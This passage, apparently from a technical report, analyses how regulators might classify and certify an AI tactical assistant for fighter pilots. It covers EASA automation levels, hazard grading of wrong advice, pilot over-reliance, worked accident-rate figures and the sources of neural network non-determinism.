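Suppose T is 9 seconds, M is 6 and P is 1, so the window is 2 seconds. If the pilot needs 3 seconds to notice the warning, judge it and press a button, the turn starts a second before the pilot can stop it.

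In this engagement the pilot cannot cross-check the decision before the assistant acts, so this is not directed automation (2A). The pilot can still intervene by breaking off the turn, which meets the definition of supervised automation (2B). If the pilot could not break off in time to matter, the function would fall outside Level 2. Some engagements would give the pilot more time, and 2A would be a reasonable description of those, but the assistant is classified by the highest level that applies in any engagement.

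However, function (d) doesn't fit neatly in 2B. It has some authority to decide, but it doesn't discuss anything with the pilot or share an understanding of the situation. It rearranges tasks in real time only in that the assistant can take control of the flight path from the pilot on its own initiative. The conditions for that transfer are fixed, which is a feature of 2A.

EASA's auto-taxi example, an experimental Boeing system that steers an airliner around an airport, shows how a regulator might handle such a mixture. The system reads back instructions to ground control without asking the crew, which gives it a little of the authority typical of 2B. It is still classified as 2A because that is the level with which it "most closely aligns". 2B is more convincing for (d), because deciding independently is the whole purpose of that function and only incidental to taxiing. However, a manufacturer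 would surely cite the taxiing case to argue for 2A.

Level 3A is also an awkward fit because EASA's newer descriptions of Level 3 refer to remote or absent users, whereas this pilot is in the aircraft. The descriptions do include operations with limited or no real-time intervention, which would suit a manoeuvre that the pilot has no time to stop. Issue 02 contains no objectives for Level 3, so a manufacturer whose function reached that level would have to rely on the draft of Issue 03.

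The three scales compare as follows:

| Function | EASA level, by analogy | PACT level | Sheridan and Verplank level |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Highlights a threat | 1A | 2, loosely, as unrequested information | 1 for the choice of action, since it offers no options |
| (b) Recommends a manoeuvre | 1B | 2, or 1 if the pilot must ask | 4 |
| (c) Flies it after acceptance | 2A, with an argument for 1B | 3 | 5 |
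| (d) Acts unless stopped | 2B, or 3A if the pilot cannot break off in time | 4, or 5 if it starts without a chance to veto | 6, or 7 if it starts without a chance to veto |

PACT and the 1978 scale separate (c) from (d) more clearly than the EASA levels do, because both have a step at which the pilot's silence starts to count as consent instead of refusal. The EASA levels have no such step, so 2A can cover both an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot goes around and an approach configuration that the pilot has ordered. The EASA levels are more useful at the lower end, where they distinguish a display that gives information from one that gives advice.

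### Comparison with Proxima

When EASA wrote Issue 02, it knew of no compelling Level 2 application outside research. A task force of its scientific committee therefore invented an example called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large transport aircraft with a single human pilot.

In the scenario, the automatic flight control system fails during the approach on a flight from Paris to Frankfurt, and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot and may start a conversation, interpret information, operate aircraft systems or talk to air traffic control. It can extend the landing gear, enter data into the flight management system and deal with failures. It listens to speech and could also track the pilot's gaze, gestures, grip on the controls, and heart or brain activity to estimate workload and detect incapacitation.

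EASA justifies Level 2B on three grounds. Proxima and the pilot share tasks and goals. Proxima can converse in natural language, and it makes decisions and takes actions that the pilot oversees and can override. It also has some authority of its own and adjusts the division of tasks in real time. The case is still undeveloped, since its paragraph on expected benefits repeats word for word the one written for the radio-frequency function.

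Function (d) shares only the authority and the override with Proxima. It cannot explain its actions, negotiate, or detect that the pilot is already turning the other way for a good reason. Proxima could announce that it is about to lower the gear and give the pilot a chance to refuse, but the assistant in (d) has only two seconds and a warning light. Many of the capabilities that EASA expects of a 2B system would be of little use in that time. A certifying authority that applied the 2B objectives to (d) would require many conversational capabilities that the function doesn't need, and might have to look elsewhere for requirements on its speed and the quality of its warning.

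A fighter assistant closer to Proxima might take over the radios and the fuel calculation while the pilot manoeuvres, and hand them back when the fight ends. It would be a much better example of collaboration than (d), even though its mistakes would usually be less dangerous. The level reflects how people and machines divide their work, so the severity of errors needs a separate assessment.

### Advice that the pilot has no time to check

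Function (b) is in Level 1B because the pilot decides. In the engagement above, a pilot who has 2 seconds left to act but needs 3 seconds to judge the advice can only follow it or ignore it. Pilots who have found the assistant right in training will probably follow it. The pilot then formally has full authority, but the trained model's output in effect determines the turn.

The definition of level 1B sets no minimum time for checking a suggestion. In the radio-frequency example, EASA assumes that the pilot checks and validates the suggestion, and notes a risk of complacency and over-reliance. A pilot can ask a controller to repeat a frequency, but has no time to check a suggestion again when a missile is approaching. EASA addresses timing elsewhere. Its definition of explainability requires information "with appropriate timing", and its 2026 conference paper suggests that authorities ask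 whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

Asking the pilot to press a button does not restore real control either. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, along with monitoring and deciding whether to intervene. On that view, the pilots in (c) and (d) have similar problems, though one presses a button to start the turn and the other to stop it.

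The most defensible course is to keep (b) in 1B, as the wording requires, and record the shortage of time as a separate finding. The authority could then require the evidence that a higher level demands for engagements where the pilot cannot check. For (c), the shortage affects the level itself, because 2A depends on the user's ability to cross-check every decision. A pilot who accepts the turn only by reflex has approved it without being able to cross-check it.

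Better explanations would help only if the pilot could absorb them quickly. The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, wants AI systems to be transparent and open to scrutiny, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A record that investigators can study after a failure would meet part of that demand, but it wouldn't give the pilot any more time. A line on the display from the missile to the aircraft might help the pilot more, because the pilot could compare it with the warning receiver at a glance.

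### A level that changes in flight

With PACT, a pilot could set evasive turns to level 2 on the way to the target and to level 4 near enemy missile sites. The assistant would behave like (b) in the first phase and like (d) in the second. EASA would still give it one level for the whole flight, the highest its capabilities reach. EASA notes that this differs from automation scales, in which the level can change with the phase of flight or after a failure.

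This is sensible for certification because the hardware and software must be fit for their most demanding use. A model that is safe only while it gives advice isn't ready to fly the aircraft in the next phase. However, the static level doesn't show the added hazard of a pilot misjudging the assistant's current authority. The pilot may believe that the assistant is only advising when it has permission to act, or may wait for it to start a turn when it no longer has permission. An applicant would have to analyse these mix-ups as well as determine the level.

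Who changes the setting also matters. EASA distinguishes an allocation scheme, which is all the tasks the system could ever take on, from an allocation pattern, which is the set of tasks it has at a given moment. The scheme is fixed throughout Level 2, while the pattern is predefined in 2A and dynamic in 2B. If the assistant switches at points on the route that the pilot chose before take-off, the pattern is arguably predefined. If it takes over turns because it detects that the pilot is overloaded, the pattern is dynamic and the assistant has one of the main features of 2B.

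### Consent before the mission

A manufacturer could claim that (d) acts with the pilot's approval, because the pilot agreed to PACT level 4 in the briefing room. If that agreement counted as approval of every later turn, the assistant would have no authority of its own under EASA's definition, and the function would look like (c), except that the pilot would have given approval two hours earlier.

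The auto-taxi case gives this argument some support. The crew confirms the planned route and activates the system, which then decides whether to stop for an obstacle, follow it or go around it. EASA still classes the system as 2A, so a system at that level can carry out an approved plan without the crew approving each decision.

But the crew on the taxiway watches the system throughout and can stop the aircraft whenever something looks wrong. The fighter pilot has agreed to a type of response without knowing whether there will be a missile, where it will come from or how low the aircraft will be. Directed automation requires the pilot to be able to check each decision, and agreeing to a response in the briefing room does not make that possible. The pilot has settled the division of tasks in advance. This makes the assistant's behaviour more predictable, which is valuable, but (d) remains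 in 2B.

Advance consent would better support a 2A classification if its terms were narrow. A pilot might permit automatic turns only above 10,000 feet, only to the left and only when two independent sensors report a missile. Each condition removes a decision from the model, and conventional software could check all three. With enough such conditions, the assistant would be carrying out a fairly specific order.

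### One product with several levels

If a manufacturer sells all four functions as one tactical assistant, the highest-level rule puts the whole product, including the threat display, in 2B or 3A. This could be expensive, because the small threat-scoring network, which would be 1A by itself, would be part of a system that has to meet the objectives for collaboration.

The obvious response for a manufacturer is to divide the product. EASA warns against splitting a system into low-level functions, though its stated concern is that this leads to levels that are too *high*. It leaves the definition of a system to each aviation domain. For aircraft, it cites an industry standard that defines a system as a combination of related items that perform one or more specific functions. Threat display and evasive manoeuvring are different enough that a manufacturer could present them as two systems, each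 with its own model.

Classifying (b), (c) and (d) separately would be harder to justify if they use the same trained model. An error in that model would appear in all three, and the pilot would see a single system that gives advice and sometimes acts. In that case, it makes sense to classify the model and everything it can cause the aircraft to do as one unit, at the level of (d).

A manufacturer seeking early approval could leave (c) and (d) out of the first version. The product would then be 1B, and the manufacturer would apply for a design change and a new classification when it added the manoeuvring functions. An authority would want to know whether the code for those functions was already on board, because EASA bases the level on the system's full capability, and turning them off in a menu does not obviously reduce that capability.

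## How serious is a wrong recommendation that the pilot relies on?

A wrong recommendation is as serious as the worst outcome of following it. If function (b) recommends a hard descending turn at 2,000 feet and the pilot flies into the ground, the assistant has contributed to the loss of the aircraft even though it doesn't control it. A manufacturer can argue for a low severity grade because the pilot is free to reject the advice, but that argument holds only while pilots keep checking the advice. They have little reason to check it if the assistant is nearly always right.

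### How a hazard assessment grades a fault

Engineers grade faults in a functional hazard assessment. They list what a system is supposed to do, ask how each function could go wrong, and work out the effect on the aircraft and its occupants in each phase of flight. They call the harmful effects failure conditions. Under the definitions in EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), both failures and errors can contribute to a failure condition, and an incorrect action by a crew member counts as an error. The assessment must therefore treat a pilot's mistaken acceptance of bad advice as part of the same chain of events as the advice itself.

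For large civil aeroplanes, each class of failure condition has a maximum average probability and normally leads to a particular development assurance level:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller margins | 1 in 100,000 | C |
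| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion | A |

Level E is for functions whose faults do not affect safety. The limit for catastrophic conditions corresponds to the term "extremely improbable", which the training company Sassofia (2024) explains as not expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

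Engineers can estimate the probability that a power supply will fail from the record of similar parts. They have no such record for programming mistakes, so the lettered assurance level prescribes how carefully people must develop and check the software. A trained model's wrong answer fits neither scheme well. No part has broken, and the developers may have followed every prescribed step, but the model still has an error rate that they can measure on test data.

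The numerical method also has recognised limits. The US civil regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because so many factors can lead to an evacuation. The regulator accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Conditions in air combat vary at least as much, so a military authority could reasonably accept similar evidence for parts of an assistant's assessment.

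### Lost advice and misleading advice

EASA's definition of a failure includes both loss of function and malfunction. For function (b), a single grade for "failure of the assistant" would hide a large difference in severity between the two. If the display goes blank and the pilot notices, the pilot flies as they would in a fighter without the assistant, which is probably a minor failure condition. If the display shows a plausible but wrong turn, the worst case is catastrophic.

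Losing the assistant can become more serious over the years. Pilots who have trained with it since flying school may be slower to choose a manoeuvre without it, and an air force may have adopted tactics that depend on it. The hazard assessment would then need revision even if the software had not changed.

If the assistant stops working and the pilot doesn't notice, the loss is a form of misleading advice. For example, if the display stays empty whenever no manoeuvre is necessary, the pilot can't tell an assistant that has stopped working from one that has found no threat, and may fly straight on towards a missile. A light showing that the assistant is running would make this an ordinary loss, which the pilot can notice, provided that the light doesn't depend on the same computer.

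### Military targets and software categories

Published loss-rate targets for fighters are less strict than the civil ones. MIL-F-9490D, an American flight-control specification from 1975, allowed flight-control failures to cause at most one loss in 100,000 flights for fighters and one in 2 million for large transports. British military regulations have used a target of about one loss in a million flying hours from all technical faults. Dividing the British target among 100 failure conditions, as in the civil derivation, would allow each condition a rate of 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times the civil allowance. Both targets were written for technical faults, not bad tactical advice.

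The US Department of Defense grades hazards with MIL-STD-882, its standard practice for system safety. In October 2024 it was using edition 882E, as amended in September 2023, according to a presentation by two department officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). A working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The department was considering whether to revise it as 882F, cancel it or adopt a non-government standard, so the details below may change.

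Under 882E a single death is enough to make a mishap catastrophic, which suits a single-seat fighter better than the civil wording about several deaths. The standard then asks how much control the software has. It has five categories, which AEDC, a US Air Force test complex, relabels A to E in its own rules. The last column applies them to the example:

| Category | What the software does | Function in the example |
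|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of intervention in time to prevent a mishap | (d), if neither the pilot nor a monitor can stop the turn in time |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware while independent safeguards have time to intervene, or displays information that requires immediate action by the operator | (c), (d) with an effective monitor, and (b) under missile attack |
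| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | (b), if other instruments reliably expose bad advice |
| 4, influential | Provides safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap | (a), in most situations |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over safety-related hardware and provides no safety-related information | None |

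Category 2 matters most here because software can belong to it without moving any part of the aircraft. If the pilot has to act on a recommended manoeuvre at once to survive, the wording of category 2 fits better than "influential", the label a manufacturer would naturally choose.

The standard sets the required work according to the software's category and the severity of the mishap. For catastrophic mishaps, category 4 software needs an analysis of its requirements and architecture, as well as in-depth safety testing. For category 2 software, the developers must also analyse the detailed design and the code. Reading the code of a neural network adds little, so the authority would have to decide what should replace the code analysis.

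### How much credit should the pilot's check earn?

When analysts classify the severity of a failure, they normally consider how crews use the system and what could mitigate the failure. A wrong altitude on one instrument is less dangerous if a second instrument shows the right one. By the same reasoning, a fighter pilot who sees the assistant recommend a turn towards the ground can ignore it. Fighter pilots are highly trained and have good reason to care about the result. Grading the function as if they would obey any instruction would be unrealistic and could make a useful display too expensive to approve.

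However, being advisory does not exempt a system from safety assessment. FAA guidance applies the safety-assessment rule to a stall warning that a manufacturer needs for compliance, even though the warning only informs the crew. The 2024 revision emphasises that applicants should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Congress asked for this in 2020, after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents discredited some assumptions about pilots' reactions.

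The credit should also depend on whether the pilot has an independent source of information. In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. EASA wrote this about tools that aviation organisations use, but the principle applies equally in a cockpit. A pilot who judges the recommended turn by the same false track that the model used will confirm the error. Looking outside or at a separate warning receiver is a much better check.

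The hardest problem is quantifying the pilot's reliability. EASA, the civil regulator, says in its summary of the guidance on flight-deck design that it is "impossible to predict the probabilities" of flight-crew error. If an applicant's safety case assumes that pilots catch 90% of wrong recommendations, EASA would not accept that figure as a prediction.

Experiments can at least show how bad the assumption might be. In a well-known study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots flew a simulator whose automated display reported a nonexistent engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. All the pilots who received the message shut down the engine, although they said on a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. An acceptance rate of 100%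 would be too pessimistic for most tactical advice, because a fire warning carries more authority than a suggested turn and the simulator contained no trained model. But the result makes it hard to assume 90% detection.

### A worked case

Let *a* be the number of recommendations per flight hour, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the pilot catches, and *f* the share of uncaught ones that are fatal. The rate of fatal accidents is then

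r = a · e · (1 − c) · f

Suppose the assistant makes 2 recommendations an hour, 1 in 1,000 is wrong, pilots catch 90% of those, and 1% of the rest are fatal. These values are invented for illustration. They give

r = 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000002

or 2 in a million per hour. A fleet of 100 fighters that each fly 200 hours a year would lose one aircraft in 25 years. If pilots catch only half of the wrong recommendations, the rate rises to 1 in 100,000 and the fleet loses one every five years.

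| Wrong recommendations caught | Fatal accidents per flight hour | Compared with the civil limit for a catastrophic condition |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 in 10 million | 200 times as high |
| 90% | 2 in a million | 2,000 times as high |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times as high |
| None | 2 in 100,000 | 20,000 times as high |

Even with very attentive pilots, this assistant does not come near the civil limit. If pilots caught 90% of its wrong recommendations, the model could still be wrong only once in 2 million recommendations to meet the limit of 1 in a billion. Under the statistical rule used earlier for equivalent performance, its developers would need about 6 million representative trials without an error to support that error rate. The assistant would also miss the less strict British target, because its rate of 2 in a million would be twice the allowance for the entire aircraft.

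The formula also underestimates the risk, because it treats the pilot's chance of catching an error as unrelated to the chance that a missed error is fatal. Suppose that 80% of wrong recommendations come in calm situations, where pilots catch 99% of them and 0.1% of those they miss are fatal. The other 20% come under attack, where pilots catch 10% and 5% of those they miss are fatal. Putting the averages into the formula, 81% caught and 1.1% fatal, gives a risk of about 4 in a million per hour. Calculating the two situations separately gives 18 in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from engagements in which the pilot has little time to check, so the assessment should grade those separately.

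To replace the assumed 90% with a measurement, developers could plant errors in simulated missions. If pilots caught all 29 planted errors, the developers could claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, assuming the trials were independent and representative. They probably wouldn't be, because a pilot who meets several errors in a week of simulator trials will start looking for them. In the worked case, the assistant makes one wrong recommendation in 500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 200 hours a year would meet one about every two and a half years.

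Flight records could provide more realistic figures, but only after the assistant has entered service. EASA expects applicants to record enough data to reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and interactions with its user. An air force could review the wrong recommendations after each mission and count how many the pilots accepted.

Until such figures exist, the safest approach is to give no credit for the pilot catching a wrong recommendation in engagements where the pilot lacks the time or an independent source to check it. Function (b) would then need the assurance level required for the worst manoeuvre it can recommend. An applicant could still claim that credit for less urgent uses, such as planning a route around a known missile site, if the software cannot give urgent advice in that mode.

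### Can explanations help pilots catch errors?

In Issue 02, EASA addresses over-reliance mainly through operational explainability, which means giving users understandable information about how a system reached its result. The requirement starts at Level 1B. For Level 1A, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient, so function (a) would need no explanation of why it ranked one track above another. This seems too lenient for a threat display, since a pilot who watches the wrong aircraft can be in as much danger as one who flies the wrong turn.

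The most useful objective for catching errors is EXP-12, which calls for explanations that let the user assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. The content EASA suggests includes the goal of the action, the weight of each factor and the sources of the data. For the descending turn, the display might need only one word to show that the supposed missile appears on radar only. A pilot whose warning receiver is silent would then have a reason to doubt the advice.

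The objectives on timing are harder to apply to an evasive turn because it is both tactical and time-critical. EASA wants information about short-term tactical actions to come before the action. But it also accepts that in a time-critical situation the user neither needs nor benefits from an explanation in real time, and that the explanation can come afterwards. The pilot still has "latent explainability", EASA's term for what users learn in training about how the system works. A pilot who knows that the model often mistakes flares for missiles can allow for this without reading an explanation.

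EASA would also adjust the detail of explanations to the user's trust. Users who trust the system may accept shorter explanations, while those with low trust may ask for more. This is sensible for keeping workload down but bad for catching errors, because it gives less detail to the pilots most likely to accept bad advice. EASA also says explainability helps build trust. An explanation that made pilots more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes would increase the accident rate in the worked case.

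That makes the accuracy of the explanation especially important. Engineers can generate a plausible reason for a network's output that has little to do with how the network calculated it. EXP-17 requires applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but Issue 02 suggests no means of compliance.

EASA also asks for an indication of how confident the system is in its output, monitoring of whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, and training on what to do when either check finds a problem. The assistant could withhold recommendations that fall below a confidence limit, so that the pilot gets no advice in some cases where the advice would have been misleading. Suppose it withholds the 5% of recommendations it is least confident in, and these include 80% of the wrong ones. The pilot then goes without advice about once in ten hours, and the fatal rate in the worked case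 falls from 2 in a million to 0.4 in a million.

But the remaining errors are wrong recommendations shown with high confidence, which pilots will find harder to catch. If pilots then detect 50% of errors instead of 90%, the fatal rate returns to its original 2 in a million. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the confidence indication with pilots as well as with data.

### The net safety benefit

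A hazard assessment covers the accidents an assistant might cause but not those it might prevent. EASA's draft of Issue 03 would partly correct this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the required assurance level lowered by one. The most catastrophic failure conditions would not qualify, and the level could not fall below a set minimum. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

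The idea comes from an existing policy for small aircraft. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) is a non-binding memorandum that aims to make safety equipment cheaper to install. EASA had found that most rotorcraft accidents in Europe involved small aircraft, and that better situational awareness or a lower workload would have helped the pilots. Under the policy, a system that would normally need level B might need only level C. The severity of the failure condition and its probability limit stay the same. EASA calls the assessment qualitative and "somewhat subjective", so a board makes the decision.

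A fighter would not qualify under the 2021 conditions, even by analogy, because they cover single-engine aeroplanes in the lower certification classes and small rotorcraft. The equipment must also address a safety concern that EASA has already identified in its published reviews or plans, and it must not change what the aircraft can do. An assistant that lets pilots try manoeuvres they would otherwise avoid would fail the last condition.

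A military authority could write its own version, but it would have to decide what counts as a safety benefit. Helping a pilot avoid hitting the ground clearly counts. Evading a missile also saves the pilot and the aircraft, but whether the assistant helps with that depends on the quality of its tactics, which airworthiness assessments do not normally judge.

The authority would also have to watch for double counting. A manufacturer might first argue that pilots will catch most bad advice, which would reduce the failure condition from catastrophic to hazardous and the assurance level from A to B. It might then claim credit for a net safety benefit to reduce the level again, to C. The first reduction would also make the second possible, since the draft reportedly excludes the most catastrophic conditions from the credit. EASA warned about a similar problem in 2021, noting that applicants might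 combine the credit with other relaxations for software.

The benefit depends on how carefully pilots check the advice. Suppose the assistant prevents 5 losses per million flight hours and its errors cause 2, as in the worked case where pilots catch 90% of the errors. The assistant then saves a net 3 aircraft per million hours. If pilots become less careful and catch only half of the errors, the assistant causes 10 losses per million hours, for a net loss of 5 aircraft. An authority that granted the credit would need to keep measuring how pilots respond to bad advice and withdraw the credit if their checking got worse.

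## In what sense is a neural network non-deterministic?

A frozen network is deterministic in the usual engineering sense, because the same input gives the same output on fixed hardware and software. People who call neural networks non-deterministic often mean something else, such as random training, variable execution time or behaviour that is hard to foresee. For a frozen tactical model, most of these problems either don't arise or have a known remedy. The two that could hold up an approval are variable execution time on some processors and the harder problem of predicting what the network will do with untested inputs.

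### Seven meanings of one word

In the glossary of Issue 02, EASA calls a system deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, defines the term similarly and adds that a frozen model on suitable hardware may qualify. It says the first certification efforts focus on such models.

Other authors use the word more loosely. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) contrasts standards that assume deterministic behaviour with AI's "adaptive and non-deterministic characteristics", but learning in service and varying outputs are separate problems. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says trained networks don't satisfy DO-178C's assumption that the same input gives the same output, because nobody can trace the weights to written requirements. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't affect whether the output repeats.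 The British notice of 2024 also used the word too broadly when it called AI "inherently non-deterministic".

An applicant has to separate the meanings of "non-deterministic" because each affects a different requirement. The requirements below come mainly from Issue 02 and apply to a fighter only by analogy.

| What people may mean | Does it affect a frozen tactical model? | Requirement affected | Remedy |
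|---|---|---|---|
| The same input gives different outputs | No, on fixed hardware and software | Repeatable tests | Control the model, software and hardware as one configuration |
| The last digits vary | Possibly | Agreement between the trained model and the installed version, within stated tolerances | A fixed order of addition, or integer arithmetic |
| Execution time varies | Yes, on multicore and graphics processors | A limit on the longest execution time | Simpler hardware and a fixed workload |
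| Two training runs give different models | Only before installation | Reproducible training and configuration management | Archive the data, tools and random seeds, and test the exact model that will fly |
| The system draws its output at random | Only if the designers want it to | Repeatable tests | Always take the highest-scoring option, or store the random seed |
| The system learns in service | No | Proof that the system cannot learn in operation | Freeze the model |
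| Outputs for untested inputs are hard to predict | Yes | Stability, robustness and coverage of the operational design domain | Learning assurance, and limits on what the model can do |

"Identical inputs" has to include everything that affects the output. Suppose function (a) averages each threat score over the last two seconds to stop the display from flickering. Two identical radar pictures can then lead to different highlights if the pictures before them differed. Testers who replay a recorded flight must therefore also restore the stored scores. Conventional tracking software also keeps data from earlier inputs, which testers must restore in the same way.

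### Why the last digits can change

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. In the common 32-bit format they keep about seven decimal digits, so the order of addition can matter. Take the three numbers 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 because it is too small to change the large number. The numbers inside a network are usually closer together in size, so the difference typically appears only in the last digits. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many partial sums in parallel, in an order that depends on how its software divides the work.

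A single GPU usually repeats its results from run to run, but GPUs of different designs can produce different results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The software selects different routines for different chips. Nvidia's matrix units also round in ways that the company has not officially documented and that vary between generations. This matters if developers test a model on GPUs in a laboratory and then install it on another chip in the aircraft. EASA wants applicants to state tolerances for comparing results from the two platforms and to assess the differences between the platforms. Applicants can skip the platform assessment if they verify all the model's properties on the type of computer used in the aircraft, which should be feasible for a network as small as the threat scorer.

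A changed digit alters the assistant's choice only when two options are nearly tied. If two tracks score 0.7310586 and 0.7310585, a tiny shift can move the highlight from one to the other. That does little harm on a display, because the two threats have almost equal scores. It would be worse if function (c) kept switching between a left and a right turn. Designers can prevent this by making the assistant keep its current choice until another leads by a clear margin. They would need this rule anyway because of sensor noise, which is much larger than rounding error. A radar error of 10 metres at 20 kilometres is one part in 2,000, while a single 32-bit rounding changes a number by at most one part in about 17 million.

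Recent work on language models has found a less obvious cause. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, on models that should have given the same answer every time. The answers varied mainly because the server processed different numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which numbers were added. With new routines, the company got identical output in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. This slowdown may be shrinking, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports routines for a large language model that keep results independent of how many requests are processed together, with minimal overhead.

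A tactical assistant could have this problem if it scores all tracks in one batch. When a twelfth aircraft appears, the scores of the other eleven might change in their last digits. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes keeping the size and layout of the batch constant. This would suit a cockpit, where the assistant could always process 50 slots and fill the empty ones with dummy tracks. Repeatability also requires every computer to have the same chip design, according to *EigenAI* (2026). An air force, which controls the equipment in each aircraft, can arrange that more easily than a data centre that buys new chips every year.

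Integer arithmetic removes the problem, because integers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available bits. If the threat scorer uses 8-bit integers, each unit in its second layer adds 64 products of at most 16,384. The sum cannot exceed about 1 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) presents this approach for ARM processors. But rounding the weights to 8 bits changes the function slightly, so developers have to test the integer version itself.

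### When the answer comes at a different time

A correct recommendation that arrives late can be as useless as a wrong one. In the missile engagement considered earlier, the pilot had 2 seconds to veto the turn because the assistant needed 1 second for processing and display. If those steps occasionally took 1.5 seconds, the pilot would have 1.5 seconds. Certification therefore depends on the worst-case execution time rather than the average.

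On a multicore processor, several programs run at once and share memory, so one may have to wait for another. This also affects conventional software, and the Military Aviation Authority's introduction to certifying multicore processors in safety-critical aircraft systems does not treat AI as a special case. EASA expects its existing guidance on multicore processors to work for neural networks too. It is less confident about GPUs, citing "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining", and says they will need their own guidance. Its existing hardware guidance does cover chips that engineers configure or build for one purpose.

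The threat scorer performs 5,440 multiplications for every track, whatever the track looks like. Updating fifty slots 20 times a second takes about 5.4 million multiplications a second, a light load for one ordinary processor core. A manufacturer could therefore run function (a) without GPUs, and the dummy tracks would keep the workload constant. A network that interprets camera images needs far more arithmetic and may need GPUs.

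Hardware with predictable timing and arithmetic is another possibility. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) evaluated a Groq accelerator chip for running trained networks and found that it helped reproducibility. Some of the researchers worked for a Groq subsidiary, and the study was about scientific computing and deep learning. A chip maker would still have to produce the evidence required for avionics hardware.

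### Randomness in training, output and learning

Developers normally start training from random weights and present the examples in random order, so training the same network twice can produce different models. On parallel processors, small differences in rounding can add to this variation. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters produced a vastly different final model. Two models that each misjudge 1% of situations could disagree in up to 2% of situations, so testing one cannot replace testing the other.

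This variation stops when the developers freeze the model, because the authority approves one particular set of weights. EASA still asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, and it names random initialisation as a possible source of instability. It suggests that developers resample the data and estimate how much the results vary. They do not have to obtain identical weights each time, although identical weights would help an accident investigator who wanted to rebuild the model. EASA also expects applicants to keep the data sets and data-processing tools under configuration control.

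Some systems add randomness on purpose. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random, so even a frozen model can give different answers to the same question. Developers can remove this source of variation by always selecting the most probable piece or by starting the random-number generator from a stored value, called a seed. A manoeuvring model trained by reinforcement learning may also draw its actions at random. Keeping this randomness could be tactically useful, since an enemy who has seen the same evasive turn several times can anticipate it. The authority would then need evidence that every turn the model can draw is safe, and the aircraft should record the seed so that investigators can replay the decision.

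Even a system that learns in service could be perfectly repeatable if testers fed it the same experience in the same order. But once it learns in service, the aircraft no longer carries the function described by the approval evidence. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* notes that the US civil regulator separates "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and needs additional oversight. EASA currently does not accept applications with online learning, and applicants must confirm that their system has no capability for it.

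### Why covering every line of code says little

The threat scorer can pass DO-178C's coverage tests without being shown to work, because developers cannot turn its requirements into explicit lines of code, a difficulty that *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also describes. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the effect on testing. Let x₁ be an aircraft's nearness and x₂ its closing speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

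h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₁ + w · h₂

Suppose that one training run produces w = 1 and another produces w = −4. The code is the same in both cases.

| Track | x₁ | x₂ | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attacker at medium range | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Aircraft close behind, at almost the same speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Distant aircraft, closing slowly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

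Testing the fast attacker alone runs every line and covers both outcomes of the program's only real decision, whether a sum is negative, because the sum is positive for h₁ and negative for h₂. One test therefore gives full coverage even under the strict rule for the most critical software, and both versions pass. Yet the version with w = −4 ranks an enemy on the fighter's tail below a distant aircraft that poses little threat.

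Counting the combinations of active and inactive units would be more informative, but it soon becomes impractical. The threat scorer has 128 hidden units. If they worked like the two above, there could be up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸, although many could never occur.

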